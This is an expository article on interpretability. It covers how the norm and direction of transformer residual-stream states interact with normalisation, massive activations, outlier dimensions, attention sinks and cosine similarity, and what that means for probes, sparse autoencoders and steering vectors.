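# Magnitude and direction in reading and steering neural network representations

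## What norm and direction mean inside a transformer

A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and revises that vector many times before it predicts the next word. Each vector has a length, called its norm, and a direction. Interpretability researchers, who study what a network's internal states represent, mostly look for concepts in the directions, such as one direction for positive sentiment and another for refusing a request. Norms vary widely between words and between stages of the computation, and many interpretability tools combine norm and direction in a single number. How much harm this does depends first on how the network itself handles the norm.

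### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that Meta's Llama models use and that later open models such as Qwen and Mistral largely follow. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and an embedding table gives each token a starting vector of fixed width d. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights that sum to one over that token and the earlier ones, then uses them to mix information from those positions. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it receives rather than replacing it.

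The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that blocks read from and write to, and that does no processing itself. What a block writes stays there until a later block writes the opposite. Below, h is the residual stream at one token position and one depth, also called the "state" or "activation".

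### One vector, three magnitudes

Any nonzero state splits into a norm and a direction:

h = r·u, where r = ‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²) and u = h/r

The vector u has length 1, and so does s, which points along a concept's direction. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) defines the concept score as c = ⟨u, s⟩, the cosine of the angle between the state h and the concept direction. The score runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the state's norm r. The projection of h onto s is ⟨h, s⟩ = r·c, which scales with r.

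"Magnitude" can mean the norm r of the whole vector, the projection r·c on one concept, or the value h_i of one coordinate. These can differ greatly. A state of norm 100 with a concept score of 0.05 has a projection of 5, while a state of norm 10 with a concept score of 0.4 has a projection of 4. The longer state has the larger projection, although the shorter one is much more closely aligned with the concept. A single coordinate can also account for most of the norm. If a state of width 4,096 has one coordinate at 1,000 and all the others at 1 or −1, its norm is about 1,002, but removing the large coordinate reduces the norm to about 64.

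A large coordinate does not necessarily dominate the norm, though. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, studied the extreme coordinate values that trained models develop at a few tokens. When they zeroed the largest coordinate, the token's root mean square (the norm divided by √d) changed by only about 5 per cent, because several other coordinates were also large. They also found that the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median one can keep rising during training while the largest coordinate shrinks, because the median shrinks faster. They warn that confusing such measures is the easiest way to misread the phenomenon.

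Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. The rotation preserves norms, cosines and projections but changes the coordinates. No coordinate is special in this idealised picture, so when a trained model keeps its extreme values in a few fixed coordinates, that needs a separate explanation.

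### The linear representation hypothesis

The practice of looking for concepts in directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known statement comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Each feature of the input (a property such as "this text is in French") has a direction W_i, and when several features are present with strengths x_i, the state is their weighted sum:

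h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

The directions can outnumber the dimensions if they are nearly, rather than exactly, orthogonal and few features are active at once. The same work calls this superposition.

Whether the linear representation hypothesis is true depends on the version. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples: transformers place the days of the week on a circle, and one kind of recurrent network stores token position in concentric shells. The weak form has plenty of support but is almost impossible to refute. A third, causal version, from Park and colleagues, requires that a concept's direction can be used both to measure the concept and to change it, but the proofs cover only the last layer. The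 survey concludes that a claim of linearity becomes testable once it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset. The definition alone can determine the result. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished white pieces from black with 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but reached 99 per cent when trained to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

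None of these versions settles what the norm does. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, observe that the hypothesis as usually formulated gives magnitude no stated role. A refinement by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) comes closest to giving it one. Olah drops the requirement that every feature be one-dimensional but keeps the requirements that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature makes it more intense. On this account, a feature's strength is the length along its own ray, while the norm r of the whole state combines the strengths of all the features. If the feature directions are orthogonal unit vectors, then r² = x₁² + x₂² + …, so one feature at strength 10 and a hundred features at strength 1 give the same norm of 10.

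If every x_i in a state grows tenfold, all the projections grow tenfold but the concept scores stay the same, so it is unclear whether each concept is now ten times as intense or as intense as before. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in what they count as the same representation. Rescaling the space uniformly leaves cosines unchanged, but norms and intervention strengths are meaningful only once the scale is fixed. As an example of mixing claims that depend on scale with claims that don't, they cite a well-known study by Arditi and colleagues of how chat models refuse requests. One experiment adds a "refusal" vector at its natural length, which affects the outcome. Another removes the component along that vector, which depends only on the vector's direction. Both interventions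 work, and the study presents both as evidence for a single refusal direction.

Four tools built on this picture recur in everything that follows.

- A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that someone trains to read a property from activations. Its score is w·h + b, with learned weights w and an offset b.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.
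- A steering vector is a direction along which an experimenter changes activations while the model is running, in order to change its behaviour. The standard recipe replaces h with h + αs, for some chosen strength α.
- A monitor is a probe or SAE feature that runs during deployment and raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold.

In their plain form, all of these methods use h without normalizing it. Doubling h doubles a probe's w·h, and adding αs changes both the angle and the norm of h, as Aparin and Gaintseva stress. Probe weights and steering vectors are both arrays of d numbers in code, but they transform differently under a change of coordinates. Yao and colleagues show that if the change multiplies states by an invertible matrix A, a steering vector must also be multiplied by A, while probe weights must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of A. The two rules agree when A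 is a rotation but differ when A stretches the space, even uniformly.

Whether these tools can rely on a linear picture is an empirical question. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues stress the stream's linear, additive structure and fold normalisation into the neighbouring weights, "up to a variable scaling". The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that additivity is of little help. Adding v at one layer does not simply add v to a later state, because every block in between recomputes its output through nonlinear steps, including normalisation. Steering often works anyway, but the architecture does not guarantee it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists some of the ways the linear picture fails in practice: directions drift across layers and languages, magnitudes can saturate, and orthogonality is rarely perfect.

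### What normalisation removes

The "variable scaling" is where the norm goes. Before a block does anything else with a state, a normalisation step brings it to a standard length. Ba and colleagues introduced the older form in *Layer Normalization* (2016):

LayerNorm(h)_i = g_i · (h_i − μ)/σ + b_i

Here μ is the mean of the state's d coordinates, σ is their standard deviation, and g_i and b_i are a gain and an offset that the model learns for each coordinate. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean contributed little, and proposed a simpler version, RMSNorm, which performed about as well in their tests and ran faster:

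RMSNorm(h)_i = g_i · h_i / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d)

Since RMS(h) = r/√d, the second formula becomes RMSNorm(h) = √d · g ⊙ u, where ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The output therefore doesn't depend on the norm r. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that every state lands on a sphere of radius √d before the gains act, and that the gains stretch this sphere into an ellipsoid. LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the state's mean. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) shows that this subtraction deletes the part of the state along the uniform vector (1, 1, …, 1), and that no later step can recover it. For a LayerNorm model, then, the relevant norm and direction are those of the state after centring.

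Multiplying h by 10 also multiplies RMS(h), μ and σ by 10, so neither output changes. In software this is only approximately true, because implementations add a small constant ε under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. The code in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) sets ε to 10⁻⁶. This makes no practical difference for a state whose root mean square is 1. At a root mean square of 0.001, however, ε is as large as the mean square itself, and the output is about 29 per cent too short.

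Before applying its gains, RMSNorm divides every coordinate by the same number, so a large coordinate stays large relative to the rest. In the earlier state with one coordinate at 1,000 and the rest at 1 or −1, the root mean square is about 15.7, so this division takes the large coordinate to about 64 and the others to about 0.064 or −0.064. An extreme coordinate therefore turns the direction towards its own axis and shrinks the other coordinates in the next block's input. Normalisation cancels a change in scale only when it applies to all the coordinates together. Similarly, when a single feature grows stronger, it rotates the state, and the next block receives the rotated direction. A feature's intensity can therefore be represented by scaling even though normalisation discards the state's length.

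### The same reading, an unequal effect

In the usual design, pre-norm, the block reads a normalised copy and the stream itself stays as it was:

h_next = h + F(Norm(h))

F is the attention or feed-forward computation. If a block receives 10h instead of h at some position, with all other positions unchanged, Norm(10h) equals Norm(h), so F produces the same update, a. Other tokens that attend to this position are also unaffected, because attention uses the normalised copy. But the block adds the update to the unnormalised state, so the result is 10h + a instead of h + a. Since 10h + a points in the same direction as h + a/10, making the state ten times longer has the same effect on the direction of the result as making the update ten times smaller.

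*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) uses this asymmetry to argue for a new architecture. To illustrate the asymmetry, suppose two states share a direction but have norms 10 and 100, and a block adds to each an update of length 5 at right angles to it, along some concept direction s. Each state turns by an angle whose tangent is 5 divided by the state's norm, which is about 27° for the first state and 3° for the second.

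| | State of norm 10 | State of norm 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Input the block reads | same | same |
| Length of the update | 5 | 5 |
| Norm afterwards | 11.2 | 100.1 |
| Turn | 26.6° | 2.9° |
| Projection on s afterwards | 5 | 5 |
| Concept score afterwards | 0.45 | 0.05 |

If a block adds the same update of length 5 at right angles to a state of norm 10 and a state of norm 100, projections show the concept written equally strongly into both. But the next block receives only each state's direction, so the signal it gets from the longer state is about one-ninth as strong. The update rotates the shorter state by 26.6 degrees, and the block would need an orthogonal update of length 50 to rotate the longer state as far. A right angle is close to the best case for rotation. At any angle, an update of length 5 can rotate the shorter state by at most 30 degrees and the longer one by at most 2.9, and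 an update that points along the state does not rotate it at all.

The norm barely affects what the next block reads, but it determines how far that block and all later ones can change the state. In a pre-norm model, this is the main way the norm affects the output, because the model normalises the state once more just before the prediction. Scaling the last state therefore leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Scaling up an earlier state can change them, because every later update is then smaller relative to what was already there.

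A small change δ to the state changes the output of RMSNorm, before the gains, by (√d/r) times the part of δ perpendicular to u. The effect of a steering vector of fixed length is therefore inversely proportional to the norm of the state. Gradients, the signals that training sends backwards through the network, are also scaled by √d/r when they pass through the normalisation. This is why McClendon and colleagues describe magnitude as having almost no effect on the forward computation but mattering in the backward one.

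A block could make up for the difference by writing longer updates into longer states, but only on average. Figliolia and Millidge point out that the normalised copy carries no record of how long a particular token's state was, so the block's updates are too large for short states and too small for long ones. Larger output weights would help where states are generally long, as they tend to be in later layers, but weight decay, a routine training penalty that pulls weights towards zero, limits their growth. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the length of each layer's contribution relative to the state in Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school mathematics problems. This ratio held steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and recovered only in the last few layers. The smaller updates still mattered,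 since skipping layers in the second half harmed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping earlier ones, though it barely affected later computations.

Figliolia and Millidge's remedy is to scale each update with the state's current norm, so that a block turns long and short states equally. Their models outperformed standard transformers, and the gap grew with depth. This is some evidence that ordinary models perform worse because the norm affects how far each update turns the state. However, the redesign also removes the part of each update that lies along the state and adds learned controls on update size, so the gain can't be attributed to the norm alone. Some existing models go part of the way with sandwich norm, which normalises a block's output as well as its input. What the block reads still doesn't depend on the state's norm, and learned gains control the length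 of the updates, but an update of fixed length still turns a long state less than a short one.

Yao and colleagues hold that a quantity belongs to the description of a model, not to the model itself, if it can change when the weights are re-expressed without changing what the model computes. The absolute norm is one such quantity. If a pre-norm model has separate embedding and output tables, multiplying the embeddings and every block's output weights and offsets by 7 makes every state seven times longer. Each block still receives the same input after normalization, so the predictions are identical, aside from the effect of the small constant ε. A difference between a norm of 300 in one model and 30 in another is therefore not informative by itself. Ratios within a model can be compared between models, such as one token's norm to another's, or the length of an update to that of the state it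 is added to.

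## Measuring norms and finding the outliers

Only ratios between norms carry over from one model to another, so the first job with a new set of activations is to find out which ratios are large. Four measurements do this:

1. Plot the norm r of each token's state against layer and against token position, separately for each model.
2. At each layer, compute the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of r divided by its mean. Do this once over all tokens and once at a single position, such as the last token of each prompt.
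3. List the largest coordinates by absolute value, with the index of each coordinate and the token that carries it.
4. Subtract the mean state and find the first principal component (PC1), the single direction along which the states vary most. Divide the variance along PC1 by the total variance, then repeat without the first token of each text.

A single token can determine the CV and the PC1 share. Suppose a text has 128 tokens, of which 127 have states of norm 10 in random directions and one has a state of norm 1,000. The CV is about 490 per cent, and PC1 accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance. Without the long state, the CV is zero and no direction dominates the variance. Some Llama and Qwen models produce a similarly high CV and PC1 share on ordinary text.

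### Growth with depth

Norms usually rise from layer to layer in pre-norm models. In measurements from 2023, the norm of a typical state in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, grew by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41, almost fivefold in total. The first token's norm rose much more steeply in the early layers. In some other models the norm fell in the last two layers.

Part of the rise is simple geometry. When a block adds an update a to a state h, the new norm follows from

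‖h + a‖² = ‖h‖² + 2⟨h, a⟩ + ‖a‖²

The norm therefore grows unless the update points against the state, and Figliolia and Millidge describe this as a built-in bias of addition. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works out that if every layer adds an independent update of length 1, the norm after L layers is about √L. This growth slows from roughly 10 per cent per layer at layer 5 to 1 per cent at layer 41. For the norm to grow by a steady 4.5 per cent per layer, the updates must lengthen along with the state. If they are at right angles to it, each layer's combined update must be about 30 per cent as long as the state.

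The 2023 explanation is based on normalisation. To delete a vector v from the stream, a block has to write −v at the right length, but that length can't be computed from its normalised input. It is easier to write new information at a slightly larger size, so that the old information becomes relatively smaller. *Learning in Compact Spaces* similarly argues that the next layer needs an output of length about √L to overwrite what the previous L layers wrote.

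There is decent evidence that the growth is built into GPT2-XL's weights. The attention weights grow at about the same rate as the attention outputs, and the outputs of the feed-forward blocks grow exponentially in length from layer 30 to layer 43, even when the inputs are random vectors of standard length. This doesn't show why training favours the growth, so the explanation remains a guess. Weight decay should discourage such growth, but the learned gains in the normalisation steps can supply the extra scale, and training recipes often exempt them from weight decay.

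How much norms grow also depends on the architecture. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several designs that limit the growth, including one that divides each block's normalised input by √(ℓ+1) at layer ℓ and another that normalises each block's output. In Figliolia and Millidge's comparison, standard models reached norms up to 120 times those of their norm-agnostic design. A threshold or steering strength in absolute units therefore applies only to one layer of one model. In GPT2-XL, for example, a vector of fixed length is about one-fifth as large relative to the state at layer 41 as it is at layer 5.

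### Variation between tokens

Aparin and Gaintseva measured norms in seven models on ten collections of text, including news, code, stories and scientific articles. The table gives the average CV three-quarters of the way through each network.

| Model | Last prompt token | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 15.4% | 365.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% | 89.6% | 126.1% |
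| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 12.5% | 140.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 15.7% | 149.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 13.7% | 220.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 11.0% | 478.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 21.1% | 99.6% |

At the last prompt token, Llama and Qwen norms are fairly uniform. In a summary of their work, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) report typical variation of 10 to 15 per cent across the middle layers of both families, with lower values only in the final layer. Pooling all prompt tokens raises the CV enormously because the first token's state has a far larger norm than the rest, as in the 128-token example. A CV is therefore hard to interpret unless its author says which tokens it includes.

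In Gemma, by contrast, the CV at the last prompt token ranges from 17 per cent on biomedical questions to 88 per cent on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this difference to the extra normalisation that Gemma applies to each block's output. That is plausible, but they tested only one Gemma model and did not vary the normalisation by itself.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) takes the opposite view, that norms are so uniform that nearly all variation is directional. Across seven models, it found that the CV fell roughly as one over the square root of the width, as theory predicts for vectors with many independent coordinates. But this scaling doesn't determine how large the CV is. For 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates, the theory predicts a CV of about 1.1 per cent. The 8B Llama models have that width, but their CV is about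 seven times as large even at the last prompt token.

The same work's claim that extreme coordinates add little variance, because they stay roughly constant across inputs, applies at best to comparisons of the same position in different texts. These coordinates differ greatly between positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured PC1's share of the variance at the middle layer of ten models, with all positions pooled. It was 70 per cent in Gemma-2-9B, 78 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, 97 per cent in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and 99.9 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B.

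Leaving out the first position reduced the share from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B, where other tokens also have extreme values. A cutoff on the norm can catch those tokens. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on activations from Qwen models, and each removed about 0.8 per cent of the states. Hardly any states had norms between 5 and 20 times the median, so the exact cutoff made little difference.

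PC1's share of the variance also depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 93 to 94 per cent at layers 3 and 12 but only 11 per cent at the last layer. Checking only the last layer can easily miss a problem in the middle of the network, where researchers usually attach probes and sparse autoencoders.

### Outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks

The list of largest coordinates often reveals outlier dimensions and massive activations, and people easily confuse both with attention sinks. An outlier dimension is a coordinate, a massive activation is one value at one coordinate and one token, and an attention sink is a token.

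| | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier dimension | Magnitude above 6 at more than 6% of tokens and 25% of layers, in more than 90 of 100 texts | 10 coordinates in LLaMA2-7B |
| Massive activation | Magnitude above 100 and around 1,000 times the median or more | A value of 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median is 0.2 |
| Attention sink | High average attention from later tokens, whatever the token means | The first token of a text |

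Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed the criterion for massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They take the median over all coordinates of all tokens at the same layer. They call the definition loose, but the gap between massive activations and the rest is usually obvious. At one layer of LLaMA2-13B, the two largest values are 1,264 and 781, the third is 51 and the median is 0.4. In Mixtral-8x7B, the largest value is 7,100 and the median is 0.3. The gap is less clear in LLaMA2-7B, where the four largest values range from 2,622 down to 477 and the fifth is 157, nearly 800 times the median.

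Massive activations always appear in the same few coordinates of a given model. These are 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B, and 2100 and 4743 in LLaMA2-13B. The tokens that carry them vary more. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, they appear only on the first token. In LLaMA2-7B, they also appear on the first full stop or line break, and in models such as Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, they also appear on other punctuation and on words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of". For the first token, position matters far more than content. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried nearly every vocabulary item at the start of a text in seven Llama and Qwen models, and at least 98 per cent of the items developed massive activations there, though they rarely did so elsewhere.

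The test for outlier dimensions comes from Dettmers and colleagues, who studied how to store models in low-precision numbers. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied it and found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which contained the massive activations. A search for coordinates that are large on average can therefore miss the most extreme values in the model. The thresholds of 6 and 100 also depend on the model's arbitrary overall scale, whereas the ratio of 1,000 does not.

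Massive activations vary little across texts relative to their size, but their absolute variance can be large. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, which gives a variance of about 20,000. If each of the other 4,095 coordinates had a standard deviation of 0.6, the top of the range Sun, Chen and colleagues found at more ordinary places, their combined variance would be only about 1,500. One coordinate that is nearly constant relative to its size can therefore dominate the variance even at a fixed position. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest activation has a standard deviation of only 15, so it would not dominate.

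Attention sinks need a separate test because they are defined using attention weights. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes them as a small set of tokens that consistently receive disproportionate attention. To find them, *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) takes the attention each token receives from later tokens, averages it over heads and layers, and divides by the number of later tokens that could attend to it. Without this division, early tokens would score higher because more tokens come after them.

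In standard transformers, the tokens with massive activations are usually also the sinks, so ranking tokens by magnitude is a reasonable shortcut for finding sinks. But a model without massive activations can still have sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with a bounded function of each coordinate in place of RMSNorm. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, while their measure of how common sinks are rose from 46 to 61 per cent.

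### Why the coordinate axes are special

Rotating the whole d-dimensional residual stream leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, so a feature should lie in an arbitrary direction, with about 1/√d of its length on each coordinate. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigate what breaks this symmetry.

Their test uses kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. For one state, it is the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like draws from a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3. A much higher value means the axes are special, though a value of 3 does not prove that they aren't. The kurtosis is about 4,060 for the earlier example of 4,096 coordinates with one at 1,000 and the rest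 at 1 or −1.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found values far above 3 in a model with 200 million parameters, and after a random rotation of the same activations the values fell to almost exactly 3. They then tested the possible causes:

- Layer normalisation treats coordinates individually through its mean and gains. A version without this dependence left the heavy tails in place.
- Computers round numbers coordinate by coordinate. But rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, so the finished model does not need its original axes.
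- Training might need special axes. They trained one model with a fixed rotation between the stream and all the layers, and another with a different rotation at every read and write. Both learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis in the stream was almost exactly 3.

In the model with a single shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the rotated coordinates that the layers computed in. With independent rotations, only small tails remained. The layers therefore seem to produce the outliers together when they all work in the same coordinates. The remaining possible cause was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight according to that weight's own gradient history, so its updates depend on the choice of axes.

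Elhage, Lasenby and Olah considered it unproven that Adam causes outlier activations, but later work has strengthened the evidence. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced OrthoAdam, which computes Adam's running averages in rotated coordinates, and this nearly eliminated the outliers. *S2D* (2026) reviews several such results, including evidence that kurtosis is much lower in models trained with plain gradient descent, which does not rescale each weight's update separately. Adam is probably not the only influence, though. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found the most extreme kurtosis, above 1,000, in the layer where the representations of different inputs had become most alike. It also found that scaling down each block's contribution reduced the outliers.

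Training a model differently can prevent outliers, but a model that already has them may depend on them. Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, at the layer where they first appear. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 5.47 to infinity, and its average accuracy on five question sets fell from 69 to 37 per cent. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm, and neither did setting the massive ones to their average values. An analyst should therefore remove outliers only from a copy of the activations, so that the running model is unaffected.

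### What outliers do to cosine similarity

Cosine similarity ignores the norm, but extreme coordinates still distort it because they turn the direction. Take two unrelated vectors of 1,000 coordinates. Their entries are random, with mean zero and a typical size of 1, except that both vectors have the value 100 in the same coordinate. That coordinate adds 10,000 to the inner product, while the others roughly cancel. Each squared norm is about 10,000 + 999, so

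cosine ≈ 10,000 / 10,999 ≈ 0.91

Without the shared coordinate, the cosine would be about 0, give or take 0.03. If the other 999 coordinates have a cosine of ρ between them, the full vectors have a cosine of about 0.91 + 0.09ρ. As ρ rises from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the full cosine rises only from about 0.91 to 1.

Concept scores can fall for the same reason. If the concept direction s has no component on the extreme coordinate, adding 100 to that coordinate leaves the projection onto s unchanged but raises the norm from about 32 to 105, so a concept score of 0.40 drops to 0.12.

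An extreme coordinate compresses the range of cosine similarities without changing which pairs are most similar if its value is the same for every token, but it can reorder the pairs if its value varies. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, tested for both effects in four older language models of width 768: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They took 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and split the average cosine into the contributions of single coordinates, calling those that dominated it rogue dimensions. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average was 0.885, and three coordinates contributed 97 per cent of it. In layer 11 of XLNet, one coordinate contributed more than 99 per cent.

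They then removed the leading coordinate and measured how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. In the last layer of XLNet, the new cosines explained only 3 per cent of the variance in the old ones. In GPT-2, they explained 82 per cent with one coordinate removed, but only 23 per cent with three removed. The outliers had therefore changed which tokens looked similar, as well as raising the average cosine.

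Zeroing the rogue dimensions that dominated the cosine in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the predicted words. This is consistent with the collapse in LLaMA2-7B, because that intervention came near the start of the network and affected every later layer. By the last layer, a coordinate may have little remaining effect on the output but still distort every cosine.

Anisotropy is a high average cosine between random states, and researchers disagree about its source. Timkey and van Schijndel regard it as an artefact of a few coordinates. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, consider it a tendency of the architecture. They found it in character-level and byte-level models and in speech and vision transformers, which counts against the common theory that it arises because training pushes rare words in a shared direction.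 Most of the convolutional vision networks they tested showed little anisotropy, while even an untrained transformer block made its inputs slightly more alike. They also found that the average query and key vectors, which attention compares to set its weights, drift along a common line during training, and that attention becomes more concentrated as they do.

The two accounts explain different things and are partly compatible. Attention may push states to drift in a shared direction, and Adam may help concentrate that drift on a few axes. Calling anisotropy "inherent" still seems too strong, because one of the vision transformers that Godey and colleagues tested was not markedly anisotropic.

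*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) gives further reason to doubt it. Parupudi compared 19 similarity measures on sentence vectors from 19 transformer models, using the share of variance on the most variable coordinate as a diagnostic. In ten models, this share was below 1 per cent, and no alternative beat cosine by a useful margin. In the other nine, the best alternative improved the rank correlation with reference labels by 0.055 on average, from a cosine baseline of 0.324. Almost all of this gain came from measures that compare the ranks of coordinates.

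The diagnostic predicted the size of the gain well, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across the models. GPT-2 was the most extreme case, with one coordinate holding 41 per cent of the variance and an average cosine of 0.996 between random pairs of sentences. Scaling every vector to length 1 beforehand made almost no difference to the gains, so dividing by the norm doesn't correct for outliers.

### Choosing a correction

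Timkey and van Schijndel compared four remedies by checking whether each made the similarities between words agree better with human ratings. Parupudi's tests add evidence on two of them.

| Remedy | What it requires | Main result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean state | A sample of states | Large gains in most models | Fails in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where rogue dimensions vary too much |
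| Standardise each coordinate | The mean and standard deviation of each coordinate | The most consistent gains | No gain in the early layers of BERT |
| Remove the top principal components | A sample and a choice of how many | Cosine recovers where a few directions dominate | Sensitive to the number removed, and can delete useful information |
| Compare ranks | Only the two vectors | Gains in all layers of all four older models | Often smaller gains than standardising |

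Standardising, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, is the best default when the outliers lie along coordinate axes. It will not isolate a dominant direction that is spread over many coordinates, but removing principal components will. When Parupudi removed the top ten components from the nine affected models, cosine's average score rose from 0.324 to 0.417. The advantage of the alternative measures shrank by 87 per cent, compared with 10 per cent when he removed ten random directions. Removing the top ten components from the ten unaffected models lowered cosine's score by 0.014, so it is worth checking the variance share first.

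Ranks are convenient when there is no sample to estimate from. In the worked example, the value of 100 becomes the top rank in both vectors and adds about 0.003 to the rank correlation, instead of 0.91 to the cosine. However, ranking also discards the size of every other coordinate.

The sample also affects the correction. If one token in 128 has the value 1,000 in some coordinate and the rest have values near 1, the standard deviation of that coordinate is about 88. Standardising then puts the extreme token about 11 standard deviations above the mean, but it also shrinks the differences among the other 127 tokens almost to nothing. It is better to set aside the tokens with massive activations first and compute the statistics on the rest.

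When a result might depend on these choices, the simplest safeguard is to repeat the analysis with several of them. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) found that a measure of effective depth fell below a reference value in sixteen models, and repeated the analysis with the first token skipped, each state normalised, or PC1 removed. These changes sometimes altered the size of the gap considerably, especially in Gemma-3-12B. But all sixteen models stayed below the reference after normalisation and after the removal of PC1, and all but the small Pythia-70M did when the analysis skipped the first token.

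## How massive activations arise and what they do to attention

The tokens that carry massive activations in a standard transformer are usually also its attention sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain how massive activations lead to attention sinks in trained Llama and Qwen models. An early feed-forward block writes extreme values, which they call spikes, into a few coordinates of the first token. The residual stream carries the spikes through the middle layers, where normalisation turns them into a nearly fixed vector that attention can single out. A late block then cancels the spikes. Other researchers dispute parts of this account, and it does not explain why training produces spikes.

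### An amplifier in an early layer

Sun, Canziani and colleagues count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so LLaMA2-7B, with 32 layers, has 64 blocks. Its spikes come from block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer, and block 62 cancels them by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, which has 72 blocks, the spikes appear at block 14 and disappear at blocks 70 and 72. The blocks in between write values 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spikes into the same coordinates, so the spikes hardly change.

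The feed-forward block in these models, a design called SwiGLU, multiplies two linear projections of its input after passing one of them through a function called SiLU:

FFN(h̃) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate h̃) ⊙ (W_up h̃))

Here h̃ is the normalised state, which has length √d if the weights absorb the gains. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and takes large negative ones almost to zero. For spiking tokens in LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that its output was close to its input. Treating SiLU as the identity makes each output coordinate k a quadratic function of the input:

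FFN(h̃)_k ≈ h̃ᵀ S_k h̃

The symmetric matrix S_k depends only on the weights. For a spiking coordinate, one eigenvalue λ_k is far larger than the others, so only its unit eigenvector t matters:

FFN(h̃)_k ≈ λ_k (t·h̃)² = λ_k · d · cos²(t, h̃)

A random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/d with t, so an ordinary token produces an output of about λ_k. A state that points exactly along t produces d·λ_k. In a model of width 4,096, that is 4,096 times the ordinary output, and a state 60° away from t still produces 1,024 times the ordinary output. This is why only a few tokens spike. The spiking coordinates all have nearly the same trigger direction t, so they spike together, in ratios set by their λ_k values regardless of the token.

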